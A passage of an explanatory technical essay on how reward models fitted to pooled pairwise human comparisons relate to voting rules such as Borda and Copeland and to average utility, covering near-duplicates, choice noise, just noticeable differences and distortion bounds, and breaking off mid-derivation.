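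Halpern and colleagues argue that near-duplicates are especially likely when language models write the options. A model may produce many versions of one answer that differ only in wording, order or length, and the number of versions is a poor measure of how much people like the answer. Procaccia and colleagues prove that the standard fit is not robust to near-duplicates. In some cases, adding one changes the scores by more than a fixed amount, however similar it is to the original.

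Procaccia and colleagues propose giving less weight to answers that resemble others. Their method represents each answer as a point in a space of possible answers and weights it by the share of the space that lies closer to it than to any other answer in the data. In their illustration, the space is a square, and answers at three of its corners have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a fourth answer close to one of the outer two gives that pair a combined weight of 0.42, and the other weights fall only slightly, to 0.34 and 0.24. They prove that the weighted fit is robust to near-duplicates. The fit still ranks answers by average win rate, but the average uses these weights for the opponents.

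Procaccia and colleagues used the language model GPT-4o mini to write descriptions of Paris and to play three types of people, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. The standard fit gave descriptions of romance the highest average score, but after the researchers added near-duplicates, it gave descriptions of art the highest average score. The weighted fit's scores stayed roughly the same. The experiment used one question and simulated people, and the researchers say it does not show how common the problem is in practice. The weighted fit also requires the developer to choose a measure of how similar two answers are, and the weights depend on that choice.

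### Replacing votes with majority labels

Before fitting a reward model, developers often replace the votes on each pair with a single label for the answer that most people chose. Every pairwise win rate then becomes 0 or 1, and an option's average win rate is the share of its opponents that it beats in a majority vote. By the same proof, the fit ranks options by how many majority votes they win, which is called the Copeland rule. Without the penalty on large scores, an option that wins every majority vote would have an infinite score.

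The Copeland rule always puts a Condorcet winner first, so the fit would now put blue above red. In the three-answer example, it would rank A, B, C, the same order as average utility. But majority labels do not bring the fit closer to average utility in general. The grant answer still loses. With Singh's three voters, the fit now puts a above b, even if each voter rates the four options 10, 9, 1 and 0 from first to last choice, which gives b the higher average utility. The labels also omit the size of each majority, so a 51% win counts as much as a 99% win.

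A developer with only the pooled win rates can apply Borda's method or the Copeland rule, but not every voting rule. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that among rules that award points by position in each person's ranking, Borda's is essentially the only one that works with win rates alone. Suppose one person ranks three options b, a, c and another ranks them c, a, b. Every pairwise contest is a tie, just as it would be if the two rankings were a, b, c and c, b, a. But a has no first-place votes in the first case and one in the second, so win rates alone are not enough to apply a rule that counts first-place votes.

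### Reward models with limited flexibility

So far, the fit could set each option's score independently. A real reward model calculates every score from features of the answer, using one set of parameters, so that it can also score answers nobody has compared. Because the scores share these parameters, changing the score of one answer changes the scores of others.

When each option has its own free score and everyone prefers one option to another, the fit gives the preferred option a higher score, because it does at least as well against every other option and wins the direct comparison between the two. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proves that even this minimal guarantee can fail when the score is a weighted sum of fixed features, both for the Bradley–Terry loss and for a broad class of other loss functions.

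Their proof starts with three answers that have two features each: a at (2, 1), b at (1, 1) and c at (0, 0). A majority ranks them a, b, c, and the rest rank them in reverse. With a majority of 60%, the Bradley–Terry fit gives the first feature a weight of about 0.27 and the second a weight of zero. Ge and colleagues then add a near-copy of each answer. The copy of c has slightly less of the first feature and slightly more of the second, and everyone prefers it to c. If the copies are close enough to the originals, the weights hardly change, so the copy of c scores lower than c. The fit gets this unanimous comparison wrong because changing the weights enough to correct it would make other predictions worse.

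The same example shows that the fitted ranking can differ from a ranking that a majority supports on every pair, even when the reward model can produce the majority's ranking. Fitting to majority labels solves this problem, but Ge and colleagues prove that no rule based only on majority labels can always respect unanimous preferences in this setting. They design a rule that meets both requirements. It is limited to rankings that the reward model can produce and that respect every unanimous preference, and it fills each place from the top down with the available answer that wins the most pairwise majority votes.

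Ge and colleagues' model keeps the features fixed, whereas developers often train them along with the weights. Halpern and colleagues report that Alexandros Hollender and Sonja Kraiczy have since extended the failure to more flexible reward models. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) report in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* that Hollender and Kraiczy also show that reweighting comparisons in the Bradley–Terry loss can restore both properties.

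Dong and colleagues study reward models that cannot distinguish between some answers. They measure how much worse such a model's predictions are than predictions made from the exact win rates. They divide this excess loss into embedding loss, which comes from treating different answers as identical, and agreement cost, which comes from win rates that no single set of scores can reproduce, such as those in a cycle.

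For example, suppose three answers form a cycle in which each beats the next two thirds of the time. To predict one of these win rates correctly, the winner's score must be higher by ln 2, or about 0.69. The three differences would then add up to 2.08, but score differences around a cycle always add up to zero. The best fit gives all three answers the same score, with an excess loss of about 0.057 per comparison. If the reward model cannot distinguish two of the answers, the best fit and the excess loss stay the same, but all of the excess loss counts as embedding loss instead of agreement cost.

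In experiments on simulated preferences, joke ratings, and sushi rankings, Dong and colleagues found that more detailed representations reduced embedding loss and increased agreement cost. Their total was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. A representation that keeps all the distinctions of a simpler one can always reproduce the simpler one's scores, so its best possible fit cannot have a higher total. Where the total rose, either the scores were not the best possible fit, or the more detailed representation had lost some of the simpler one's distinctions.

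## When does the fitted utility rank options by average utility?

With unlimited comparisons and a separate score for each option, the fitted utility ranks options by Borda score, so it ranks them by average utility whenever the two orders match. With two options, this happens when the median and mean utility differences have the same sign, just as for a majority vote. With more options, the fitted ranking can be wrong even when every majority vote agrees with the averages. Any one of four conditions is enough to make it right: everyone has the same utilities, people's deviations from the average are independent and have the same distribution for every option, choice probabilities are linear in utility, or everyone's utilities are evenly spaced over the same range. The ranking can still be right when all four fail. In large populations, a looser version of the even-spacing condition can also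 make a good result very likely, though not certain.

### Everyone has the same utilities

Suppose everyone shares one utility function u, and their choices differ only through Bradley–Terry noise. The win rate of x against y is then σ(β(u(x) − u(y))). Scores equal to βu reproduce every win rate exactly, so the fit recovers the utilities up to the factor β and an added constant. Halpern and colleagues call the model "correctly specified" when a single set of scores reproduces all the win rates. In that case both the order of the scores and the gaps between them are right, which none of the other conditions guarantees.

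The order is still right if the noise takes some other form, as long as the chance of choosing x over y is an increasing function F of the difference in their utilities. Option x's Borda score is then the average of F(u(x) − u(z)) over its opponents z, and raising u(x) raises every term. *Zeroth Order Non-convex optimization with Dueling-Choice Bandits* (2019) uses this to search for the best option by testing candidates against random opponents.

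People can also differ in how noisy their choices are. Suppose half of a group choose at β = 0.1 and the other half at β = 10. With two options, a utility difference of 1 gives a fitted gap of 1.17, and a difference of 3 gives only 1.31. The better option still scores higher, but the gap is a poor measure of how much better it is.

A developer can partly check whether people share the same utilities. Under the Bradley–Terry model, if x beats y 73% of the time and y beats z 73% of the time, x must beat z 88% of the time. The color example fails this check, because blue beats red 60% of the time and red always beats green, but blue beats green only 60% of the time. But data can pass the check even when people's utilities differ. With two options there is nothing to check, and the grant answer's win rate of 41.5% is what we would see if every student lost 0.34 from reading it.

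### Deviations have the same distribution for every option

The fit can also rank options by average utility when people's utilities differ. A person's utility for option x is ū(x) + ε(x), where ū(x) is the average utility and ε(x) is that person's deviation from it. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fit ranks options by average utility if the deviations are independent across options and have the same distribution for each option. They also require that two deviations can be arbitrarily close but do not tie, which holds for uniform and normal distributions.

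Suppose a has a higher average utility than b. Since ε(a) and ε(b) have the same distribution and b has the lower average, b beats any third option c no more often than a does. When a and b are compared directly, b wins only if ε(b) exceeds ε(a) by more than the gap between the averages. The difference between two independent draws from one distribution is equally likely to be positive or negative, so b wins less than half the time. Option a therefore has the higher Borda score.

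By the same argument, a beats b in a majority vote, so all three rankings agree. They agree no matter which opponents the developer samples most often, because a does at least as well as b against every opponent.

The proof also works without full independence if a person's deviations are correlated in the same way for every pair of options. So some people can feel more strongly than others, as long as their strong feelings are not concentrated on particular options.

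The deviations can even be skewed. In the grant example, the grant answer is worth 8.8 more than its average to 20% of students and 2.2 less than its average to the rest. Suppose every answer had deviations like these, but each benefited its own random 20% of students. An answer whose average was higher by 1 would then lose only among the 16% of students who benefited from only the other answer, and would win among the remaining 84%.

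The grant answer loses because people value it differently, while the alternative is worth 0 to everyone and so has no deviations. An option that benefits a minority usually violates the condition in this way, because its deviations are larger and more skewed than those of competing options.

Larger deviations can keep the fitted utility from ranking options by average utility, even when they are symmetric. Siththaranjan and colleagues test this with options numbered from 0 to 1, where each option's average utility equals its number. Everyone agrees about the options below 0.8. For the rest, half the people get twice the option's number and the other half get nothing. The Borda score rises to 0.90 just below 0.8, then drops to 0.45 at 0.8. The best option, at 1, has a Borda score of 0.55, the same as the option at 0.45. When the researchers trained a model on comparisons from this population,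 its scores closely followed the Borda scores.

Win rates can also show that this condition has failed. *Efficient and Accurate Top-$K$ Recovery from Choice Data* (2022) notes that independent, identically distributed noise produces strong stochastic transitivity, which means that if a beats b and b beats c, each at least half the time, then a's win rate against c is at least the higher of those two rates. Independent noise can violate this if its distribution differs between options. In the three-answer example with averages of 6, 2.8 and 2, A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 90% of the time, but A beats C only 60% of the time, when strong stochastic transitivity would require at least 90%.

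### Choice probabilities are linear in utility

Suppose each person chooses x over y with probability 1/2 + k(u(x) − u(y)), where k is the same for everyone. Averaging over people gives

win rate of x against y = 1/2 + k × (average utility of x − average utility of y).

An extra unit of utility now adds the same amount to the win rate no matter who receives it. One option beats another exactly when its average utility is higher, and each option's Borda score is a constant plus a multiple of its average utility.

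With k = 0.05, low-income students always choose the grant answer and high-income students choose it 45% of the time. The overall win rate is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.45, or 56%, so the grant answer wins. The formula also gives 0.5 + 0.05 × 1.2 = 0.56.

*Reducing Dueling Bandits to Cardinal Bandits* (2014) studies a program that repeatedly offers a user two options and sees only which one the user picks. The paper uses a linear formula for the choice probabilities, so the program can treat each pick as a noisy measurement of utility and apply standard methods for learning from numerical rewards. But *Zeroth Order Non-convex optimization with Dueling-Choice Bandits* points out that one method built on a linear formula cannot be applied to Bradley–Terry choices. Their logistic curve flattens out: at β = 1, increasing the utility difference from 0 to 1 raises the chance of choosing the better option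 by 23 percentage points, while increasing it from 9 to 10 adds less than 0.01 points. The curve is nearly straight around zero, so very noisy choices come close to fitting a linear formula.

Linearity also becomes harder to satisfy as the stakes grow, because probabilities cannot exceed 1. If the grant answer were worth 1,000 to low-income students, k could be at most 0.0005, and high-income students would have to choose the grant answer 49.95% of the time. The fitted utility can therefore fully reflect a very large gain for a few people only if everyone with little at stake chooses almost at random.

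The condition also fails if k differs between groups. Suppose k is 0.01 for low-income students, perhaps because they do not yet know how much the grant could help them. They then choose the grant answer 60% of the time instead of always, and its win rate falls to 48%.

Using the same k for everyone therefore amounts to assuming a common scale of utility. Pivato (2013), in *Statistical utilitarianism*, similarly criticizes election models in which the chance of voting for a candidate depends on utility in the same way for every voter. In some of these models, candidates choose the policy with the highest total utility. Pivato objects that the shared formula introduces unjustified comparisons between people's utilities.

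### Utilities are evenly spaced

A Borda score is an average of percentile ranks, so it matches average utility if percentile ranks are a good measure of utility. They are when each person's utilities fall in equal steps from first choice to last, and the steps are the same size for everyone. As *Single-Winner Voting on Matchings* notes, maximizing total utility is then the same as finding the Borda winner.

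For example, suppose 60% of people rank three options a, b, c and the other 40% rank them b, c, a. Everyone gets a utility of 1 from their first choice, 0.5 from their second and 0 from their last. The average utilities are

a: 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6

b: 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.7

c: 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2

The Borda scores are the same three numbers. Option a is the Condorcet winner, since it gets 60% of the vote against each of the others, but b has the highest average utility and the highest fitted score.

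This result depends on how much a second choice is worth. If it is worth m instead of 0.5, b's average utility is 0.4 + 0.6m, which is higher than a's average of 0.6 only when m is more than one third. At m = 0.2, b's average is 0.52, so the majority is right and the fitted utility ranks the two options in the wrong order. The result also depends on the steps being the same size for everyone. If a's supporters have more than a third more at stake than b's supporters, a again has the higher average.

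Even spacing depends on which options are on the list. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) points out that an option's Borda score depends on the utilities of the other options, whereas its average utility does not. In this example, adding a slightly worse copy of a would raise a's Borda score to 0.73 and lower b's to 0.6, so the fitted utility would rank a first even though b would still have the higher average utility.

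### Neither rule is always better

The three-answer example from Siththaranjan and colleagues has nearly the same ballots as the 60/40 example. In theirs, 60% of people rank the answers A, B, C, 30% rank them B, C, A, and 10% rank them C, B, A. If we match the options by letter, the only difference is that 10% of people swap b and c. In both examples, the majority favors a and the fit favors b, but the option with the highest average utility differs between the two.

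| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **60/40 example** | | | |
| Average utility | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Borda score | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Fitted utility | 1.24 | 1.55 | 0 |
| **Three-answer example** | | | |
| Average utility | 6 | 2.8 | 2 |
| Borda score | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.25 |
| Fitted utility | 1.03 | 1.17 | 0 |

These Borda scores count only comparisons with other options. Siththaranjan and colleagues include self-comparisons and get 0.57, 0.60 and 0.33 for the three-answer example. The fitted utilities are for the case where every pair is compared equally often, with c's utility set to 0.

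A majority vote between a and b weights all voters equally, while the Borda score gives more weight to voters who rank the two options further apart. In the 60/40 example, a's supporters rank it one place above b, and b's supporters rank it two places above a. The first group gains 0.5 from a and the second gains 1 from b, so the extra weight matches the difference in utility gains.

In the three-answer example, the extra weight is misleading. The 60% who prefer answer a place it only one rank above b, but they gain 7 from it. Another 30% place b two ranks above a, but they gain only 3 from b, and the remaining 10% gain 1. Someone who saw only the ballots could not tell which of the two rules to trust.

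### Large populations

No real group has perfectly even spacing, but in a large population, spacing that is even on average may be enough. In *Statistical utilitarianism*, Pivato studies scoring rules, which award points according to each option's place in each person's ranking. Suppose the points for each place equal the average utility people get from the option they rank there. A person's utility for an option will differ from the points they give it, but the differences average out to zero. As the population grows, the probability that the winner's average utility is within any chosen distance of the highest average utility among the options approaches 1.

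People's rankings can follow any pattern, but once we know someone's ranking, their utilities must follow the same distribution as everyone else's and be independent of other people's utilities. Pivato also allows some people to feel more strongly than others by an unknown factor, provided this factor is independent of how they rank the options.

An option that benefits a minority violates this last requirement, because the people who rank it first also have the most at stake. In the grant example, low-income students care ten times as much as high-income students, and the error does not average out as more students of both kinds are added.

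The scoring result follows from a more general one about noisy measurements of utility. Pivato shows that, to get within δ of the highest average utility with a probability of at least 1 − p, it is enough to have

8(M²s² + e²) / (pδ²)

people. Here M limits the typical size of people's utilities, s² is the variance of the strength factor, and e² is the variance of the measurement errors. In Pivato's example, utilities lie between −9 and 9, with M = 5, s² = 1 and e² = 5. A population of 600,000 then gets within 0.2 of the best average with 99% probability. Getting within 0.1 with the same probability would take four times as many people.

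Borda's method is the right scoring rule if average utility falls in equal steps from first place to last. Pivato (2016), in *Asymptotic utilitarianism in scoring rules*, proves that the steps are equal for three options if each person's utilities are three independent draws from a symmetric distribution, sorted to match their ranking. The second choice's average utility is then halfway between those of the other two. If the distribution is uniform, the steps are equal for any number of options. Pivato credits this case to Robert Weber and says that Pierre-Simon Laplace anticipated it in 1795. Weber (1978), in *Comparison of Public Choice Systems*, concludes that Borda's method is about as effective as any voting system can be when there are many candidates.

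If the distribution is not symmetric, Borda's method can be wrong even with three options. In an exponential distribution, low values are common and high ones are rare, so people tend to like one option much more than the others. The second choice's average utility is then only a third of the way from the worst option's to the best option's. In the 60/40 example, this would make a and b equal in expected average utility, while the Borda score would still favor b.

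With four or more options, symmetry is not enough. The table shows the right points for seven options under two symmetric distributions, scaled so that first place gets 1 and last place gets −1. Pivato calculates the points for a normal distribution. The last column is for people who find each option either good or bad, with equal probability.

| Place | Borda | Normal distribution | Good or bad |
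|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2nd | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.89 |
| 3rd | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.56 |
| 4th | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The points for fifth to seventh place are the same with a minus sign. With normally distributed utilities, people feel most strongly about the options at the top and bottom of their lists. Suppose 60% of people rank x first and 40% rank it fourth, while everyone ranks y second. Under the normal scores, x gets 0.60 points per person and y gets 0.56, so x probably has the higher average utility. Under Borda's scores, y wins by 0.67 to 0.60.

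Someone with complete rankings could use the normal scores instead of Borda's. This is not possible when fitting a reward model to pooled comparisons, because Borda's is the only scoring rule that can be applied using win rates alone.

Even with complete rankings, we would need to know the distribution of utilities to choose the right points. *Beyond the worst case* (2023) describes a similar result by Boutilier and colleagues for groups of any size: the voting rule with the highest expected welfare is a scoring rule whose points depend on the distribution. *The Distortion of Binomial Voting Defies Expectation* (2023) proposes binomial voting for when the distribution is unknown. This rule uses essentially the points in the good-or-bad column, and its guarantees on expected welfare hold for any distribution.

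Some populations do not fit any single set of points. In Pivato's example of a polarized electorate, some voters like only 10% of the options and others like 60%, so a second choice is worth a lot to some voters and almost nothing to others.

The 60/40 ballots could come from a population in which 60% like only a, while the other 40% like both b and c and slightly prefer b. If a liked option is worth about 1 and any other about 0, the average utilities are about 0.6 for a and 0.4 for each of the others, but the fit still puts b first. Approval voting, in which people vote for every option they find good enough, would choose a. Pivato proves that approval voting in a large population is very likely to come close to the best average utility if the options people approve of are worth more on average than the rest, and if how strongly people feel does not depend on which options they approve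 of.

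## Can yes-or-no choices show how much people care?

If people always choose the option they prefer, a comparison shows which option someone likes better but not by how much. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that collecting more comparisons cannot make up for this. Their proof uses two options, a and b, and two populations, each split into equal halves. The table gives people's utility for b minus their utility for a.

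| | First half | Second half | Average | Win rate of b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population 1 | +3 | −1 | +1 | 50% |
| Population 2 | +1 | −3 | −1 | 50% |

An algorithm given only the comparisons gets the same data from both populations, so unless it randomizes, it must rank the options the same way for both. But b has the higher average utility in the first population and a has it in the second, so that ranking is wrong for at least one of them. If the algorithm instead puts b first with probability q, it is right for the first population with probability q and for the second with probability 1 − q, and these cannot both be more than one half.

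Recording who made each comparison would not help here either, because somewho gains 3 from b and someone who gains 1 both choose b every time. The proof also doesn't depend on an even split. If the grant answer were worth only 2 to each low-income student instead of 10, it would still win 20% of comparisons, but its average utility would fall from 1.2 to −0.4. If utilities can be arbitrarily large, we can be certain which option has the higher average only if the vote is unanimous.

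### How noise can help

Yes-or-no choices can show how much people care when the choices are partly random. Gölz and colleagues describe a simple case from earlier work by Caragiannis and Procaccia, in which each person's utilities add up to 1 and each person votes for an option with a probability equal to its utility. An option's expected number of votes then equals its total utility. Suppose one voter values x at 0.9 and y at 0.1, and two others value x at 0.4 and y at 0.6. If everyone voted for their favorite, y would win by two votes to one. With random voting, the expected number of votes is 1.7 for x and 1.3 for y, matching their total utilities.

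Bradley–Terry choices work similarly when they are noisy enough. People with little at stake choose almost at random, so their votes nearly cancel out, while people with more at stake choose more consistently. If the utilities in the grant example are divided by ten, each low-income student gains 1 from the grant answer and each high-income student loses 0.1, so average utility rises by 0.12. The table shows how often people choose the grant answer at different values of β.

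| β | Low-income students | High-income students | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 49.8% | 50.3% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 47.5% | 52.6% |
| 2 | 88.1% | 45.0% | 53.6% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 37.8% | 50.1% |
| 10 | Over 99.9% | 26.9% | 41.5% |
| No noise | 100% | 0% | 20% |

At β = 1, the grant answer wins, as it does under average utility. Its win rate peaks near β = 2 and falls below one half just above β = 5. The win rate clearly reflects the low-income students' larger stakes only if those students make mistakes fairly often. At β = 1, they reject the answer that is better for them 27% of the time.

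The win rate of 41.5% at β = 10 is the same as in the original example, where the utilities were ten times larger and β was 1, because the choice probabilities depend only on β times the utility difference. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes the same relationship using the temperature, which is 1/β. Doubling the temperature has the same effect as halving every utility difference, so someone who chose correctly 90% of the time would then choose correctly 75% of the time. A value of β therefore means little unless the units of utility are known.

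### Why large stakes get lost

When βd is close to zero, where d is a person's utility difference, the logistic curve is nearly a straight line with a slope of 1/4:

σ(βd) ≈ 1/2 + βd/4.

Averaging over people gives

win rate − 1/2 ≈ (β/4) × average utility difference.

So when β is small, a positive average utility difference gives a win rate above one half, unless the average is very close to zero. In the grant example at β = 1, the approximation gives a win rate of 53.0%, close to the actual 52.6%. At β = 5, it gives 65%, but the actual rate is 50.1%.

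The next term in the approximation is −(βd)³/48, so the error grows with the cube of a person's stakes. A low-income student has ten times as much at stake as a high-income student and contributes about a thousand times as much to this term. The approximation is therefore least accurate for people with strong preferences, which are the most important ones to capture.

We can also see this by splitting the win rate into each group's contribution. At β = 1, low-income students add 4.6 percentage points to the baseline of 50%, and high-income students subtract 2.0. At β = 10, low-income students add 10 points and high-income students subtract 18.5. Low-income students make up a fifth of customers, so they can add at most 10 points, even if they choose the grant answer every time.

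With three or more options, changing β can reverse the fitted ranking. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* gives an example with two groups of equal size.

| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility to group A | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Utility to group B | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Average utility | 4.5 | 5 | 4 |
| Borda score at β = 1 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.45 |
| Borda score at β = 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.45 |

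Option 2 has the highest average utility, but the fit puts option 1 first at β = 1. Group B likes option 2 much more than either alternative, but at β = 1 its members already choose it more than 99% of the time, so most of that strong preference has no effect on the scores. When choices are noisier, at β = 0.5, the fit puts option 2 first.

More noise also makes the result harder to detect. At β = 1, the grant answer's lead over 50% reaches two standard errors after about 1,500 comparisons. At β = 0.1, the lead is much smaller, so reaching two standard errors takes about 110,000 comparisons.

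Knowing β is not always enough to identify average utility. Procaccia and colleagues prove that pooled Bradley–Terry choices cannot always identify it, even when everyone has the same β. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* extends the result to other models of noisy choice.

### Stakes, effort or confusion?

So far, we have assumed that everyone has the same β, so a person who chose more consistently had more at stake. But someone might also choose consistently because they are paying attention or know the subject well. A student who picks the grant answer 52.5% of the time might have only 0.1 to gain and choose at β = 1, or have 1 to gain and choose at β = 0.1, perhaps after skimming the answers. Both cases give the same choice probability, so repeating the comparison can't distinguish them.

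Researchers interpret the same parameter in different ways. *MixDPO* (2026) treats it as strength of preference and lets it vary across the population. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) treats it as the commitment of the people making the comparisons, and looks for ways to get them to take more care. A developer who wants to maximize average utility should give inconsistent choices less weight if they show that someone does not care much, but should correct for the inconsistency if it shows that the person was rushing.

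In *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) interpret β as a worker's reliability, which runs from 1 for an ideal worker, through 0 for a spammer who clicks at random, to −1 for an adversary who tends to choose the worse option. Multiplying every reward by a constant and dividing every β by it leaves the choice probabilities unchanged, so the researchers fix the scale of the rewards by convention. They can then compare workers' reliability because their model assumes that everyone has the same underlying rewards.

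That assumption would fit the grant example poorly. Low-income students usually choose the grant answer, and high-income students the alternative. If both groups had the same rewards, one group would need a negative β. A model whose rewards matched the majority's preferences would therefore treat low-income students as adversaries, even though they only need different information.

Noise can also depend on which options people are comparing. Two long answers about financial aid may be hard to tell apart even for someone with a lot at stake. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) points out that random choices don't necessarily mean the options are close in utility. But it finds that differences between people's preferences can explain much of what looks like the effect of difficult comparisons in pooled data.

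A win rate near 50% could therefore mean that people care little, find the comparison difficult, or disagree strongly. Halpern and colleagues note that one comparison per person is not enough to distinguish an indifferent population from one split evenly between strong, opposing preferences. They mention response times as a possible source of further information.

### Unequal noise as unequal votes

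If β varies between people, the approximation for small β becomes

win rate − 1/2 ≈ (1/4) × average of βᵢdᵢ,

where βᵢ and dᵢ are person i's inverse temperature and utility difference. Each person's gain or loss now counts in proportion to their β. Someone with twice the β of another person has twice the influence for the same stakes, as if they had two votes.

In the grant example, the average of βᵢdᵢ is positive only if

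0.2 × β for low-income students > 0.08 × β for high-income students.

The grant answer therefore loses if low-income students' β is less than about 40% of high-income students'. For example, if β is 0.3 for low-income students and 1 for high-income students, the grant answer wins 49.5% of comparisons, even though its average utility is higher by 0.12. As with the linear formula, low-income students could lose influence this way because they did not yet know how much the grant could help them.

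Random clicking does not change which of two options wins if it is equally common in both groups. If 30% of each group's choices were random and the rest followed the model at β = 1, the grant answer's win rate would fall from 52.6% to 51.8%. But if only low-income students clicked at random, the grant answer would lose once more than about 57% of their choices were random.

Differences in β matter less when everyone chooses consistently. Raising a low-income student's β from 10 to 20 has almost no effect, because the student already chooses the grant answer nearly every time. At high β, each person has close to one full vote, whatever their stakes. Choices therefore reveal something about stakes only when people choose less consistently, which is also when differences in attention or knowledge can distort the result.

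Similar problems arise in the multinomial logit model, which extends the Bradley–Terry model to choices among several options. *Heterogeneity in General Multinomial Choice Models* (2020) notes that the standard version assumes everyone's choices are equally noisy, which can bias its estimates.

### A common unit based on noticeable differences

Some economists argue that the consistency of people's choices can provide a common scale. In 1881, Francis Edgeworth proposed using the just noticeable difference, the smallest improvement a person can detect, as a unit for comparing utility between people. Argenziano and Gilboa (2016) build on this idea in *Weighted Utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the Market*. They prove that if society's preferences meet a weak condition, society must maximize a weighted sum of people's utilities, with each person's weight equal to one divided by their just noticeable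 difference. In a later version, *Perception-Theoretic Foundations of Weighted Utilitarianism* (2018), they argue that consumer choices alone provide enough information for these comparisons.

In the Bradley–Terry model, we can define a just noticeable difference as the utility gap at which someone chooses the better option 75% of the time, although the model has no sharp threshold below which people notice nothing. This gap is (ln 3)/β, or about 1.1/β. Dividing each person's utility by this gap is the same as multiplying it by their β, apart from a constant factor. Assuming that everyone has the same β therefore means assuming that a just noticeable difference is the same amount of utility for everyone.

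This changes how we interpret the example in which β is 0.3 for low-income students and 1 for high-income students. A low-income student's gain is then about 0.27 just noticeable differences, and a high-income student's loss is about 0.09. The average is

0.2 × 0.27 − 0.8 × 0.09 ≈ −0.02,

so on Edgeworth's scale the grant answer really is slightly worse, and its win rate of 49.5% gives the right verdict.

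But a person's just noticeable difference can change even when what is at stake for them doesn't. If low-income students learned how college funding works, their β might rise from 0.3 to 1. On Edgeworth's scale, the grant answer would go from worse to better, even though the grant would still pay the same share of their college costs.

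## How much average utility can be lost in the worst case?

Comparisons may not identify the option with the highest average utility, but they can still limit how much worse the chosen option is. Suppose the grant answer gives a utility of 1 to the 20% of students who are low-income and 0 to the 80% who are high-income, while the alternative gives 0 to low-income students and 0.1 to high-income students. The average utility is 0.2 for the grant answer and 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 for the alternative. A straight vote picks the alternative, even though the grant answer's average utility is 2.5 times as high.

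The distortion of a voting rule is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility of the option the rule picks, in the worst case among populations that fit a given set of assumptions. Under those assumptions, a rule with a distortion of 4 always achieves at least a quarter of the best average, and a rule with a distortion of 1 always picks the best option. Ariel Procaccia and Jeffrey Rosenschein introduced the measure in 2006.

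The ratio of two average utilities depends on where zero is, unlike their difference. If we added 1 to every utility in the grant example, the difference would still be 0.12, but the ratio would fall from 2.5 to 1.2/1.08, or about 1.11. Results about distortion therefore assume that utilities are never negative. They also need some limit on the size of utilities, because otherwise a few people's gains could make the ratio arbitrarily high.

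### Error-free rankings

The earliest results assume that people rank the options without mistakes and that each person's utilities add up to 1. Under plurality, the option with the most first-place votes wins, so with m options the winner gets at least 1/m of the votes. Each of its supporters values it at 1/m or more, since it is their favorite and their utilities add up to 1. The winner's average utility is therefore at least 1/m². No option can average more than 1, so plurality's distortion is at most m².

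The loss can come close to this order of magnitude. Suppose there are ten options. W gets slightly more than a ninth of the first-place votes, eight others split the rest, and nobody ranks the tenth option, B, first. W's supporters value all ten options at about 0.1. Everyone else gets 0.5 from their favorite and 0.5 from B, which they rank second. W wins with an average utility of 0.011, while B averages 0.456, or 41 times as much.

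According to *Best of Both Distortion Worlds* (2023), no deterministic rule can improve on order m², even when it has everyone's full ranking. Rules that pick the winner partly at random can do better, and *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (2025) gives their best possible order as the square root of m.

By this measure, Borda and Copeland are much worse than plurality. Suppose three people each have a different favorite among a, b and c, and all rank w second. Each gets utility 0.99 from their favorite, 0.01 from w and nothing from the other two. Option w beats each of the others by two votes to one, and both Copeland and Borda select it. Its average utility is 0.01, compared with 0.33 for a, a ratio of 33. If the utilities were 0.999 and 0.001 instead, the ratio would be 333, and it grows without limit as w's utility approaches zero.

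Voting theorists had reason to find this ordering odd. Alipour and Goyal (2026) point out in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* that plurality ignores everything below first place and suffers from the spoiler effect, in which similar options split the vote and let a less popular one win. Copeland elects a Condorcet winner when one exists, and Borda also has strong theoretical support. Alipour and Goyal think results like these have limited distortion's influence on the design of real voting systems.

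Plurality does better in the worst case because a first choice must be worth at least 1/m when utilities add up to 1, whereas a second choice can be worth nothing. In the two examples above, most or all people rank the same option second. That option is worth 0.5 to them in one example and 0.01 in the other, and rankings don't show this difference even when they contain no errors.

Many researchers responded by studying a different model, in which people and options are points in a space and an option's cost to a person is the distance between them. Distortion is then a ratio of average costs. *Beating Metric Distortion 3 by Randomizing over Two Candidates* (Seddighin and Seddighin, 2026) reports that the best deterministic rules have a distortion of 3 and the best randomized rule so far has 2.1248. But Gölz and colleagues consider this model too restrictive, because if two people both like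 x and one of them also likes y, the other must like y too. Low-income and high-income students might both like an answer about application deadlines, though only one group wants to read about the grant.

### Linear bounds on win rates

Noisy choices can limit the loss without this restriction. Suppose each person's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and everyone makes Bradley–Terry choices with the same β. In the example with w, the people who gain 0.01 from w and nothing from a now choose w over a only slightly more than half the time. At β = 5, w gets 34% of the vote against each of the other options, so neither Borda nor Copeland selects it.

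Gölz and colleagues turn this observation into a general bound by comparing the logistic curve with two straight lines. Let d be a person's utility for x minus their utility for y. The curve is steepest at d = 0, where its slope is T = β/4. The straight line from the curve's value at d = 0 to its value at d = 1 has a smaller slope, C = σ(β) − 1/2. Between these two points the curve bends downward, so it lies above the second line and below the first. For negative d, it is the other way around. This gives

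σ(βd) − 1/2 ≤ Td if d is positive, and σ(βd) − 1/2 ≤ Cd if d is negative.

Since T is at least as large as C and utilities are not negative, both cases imply

σ(βd) − 1/2 ≤ T × (utility of x) − C × (utility of y).

The right-hand side is linear in the two utilities, so we can average over people:

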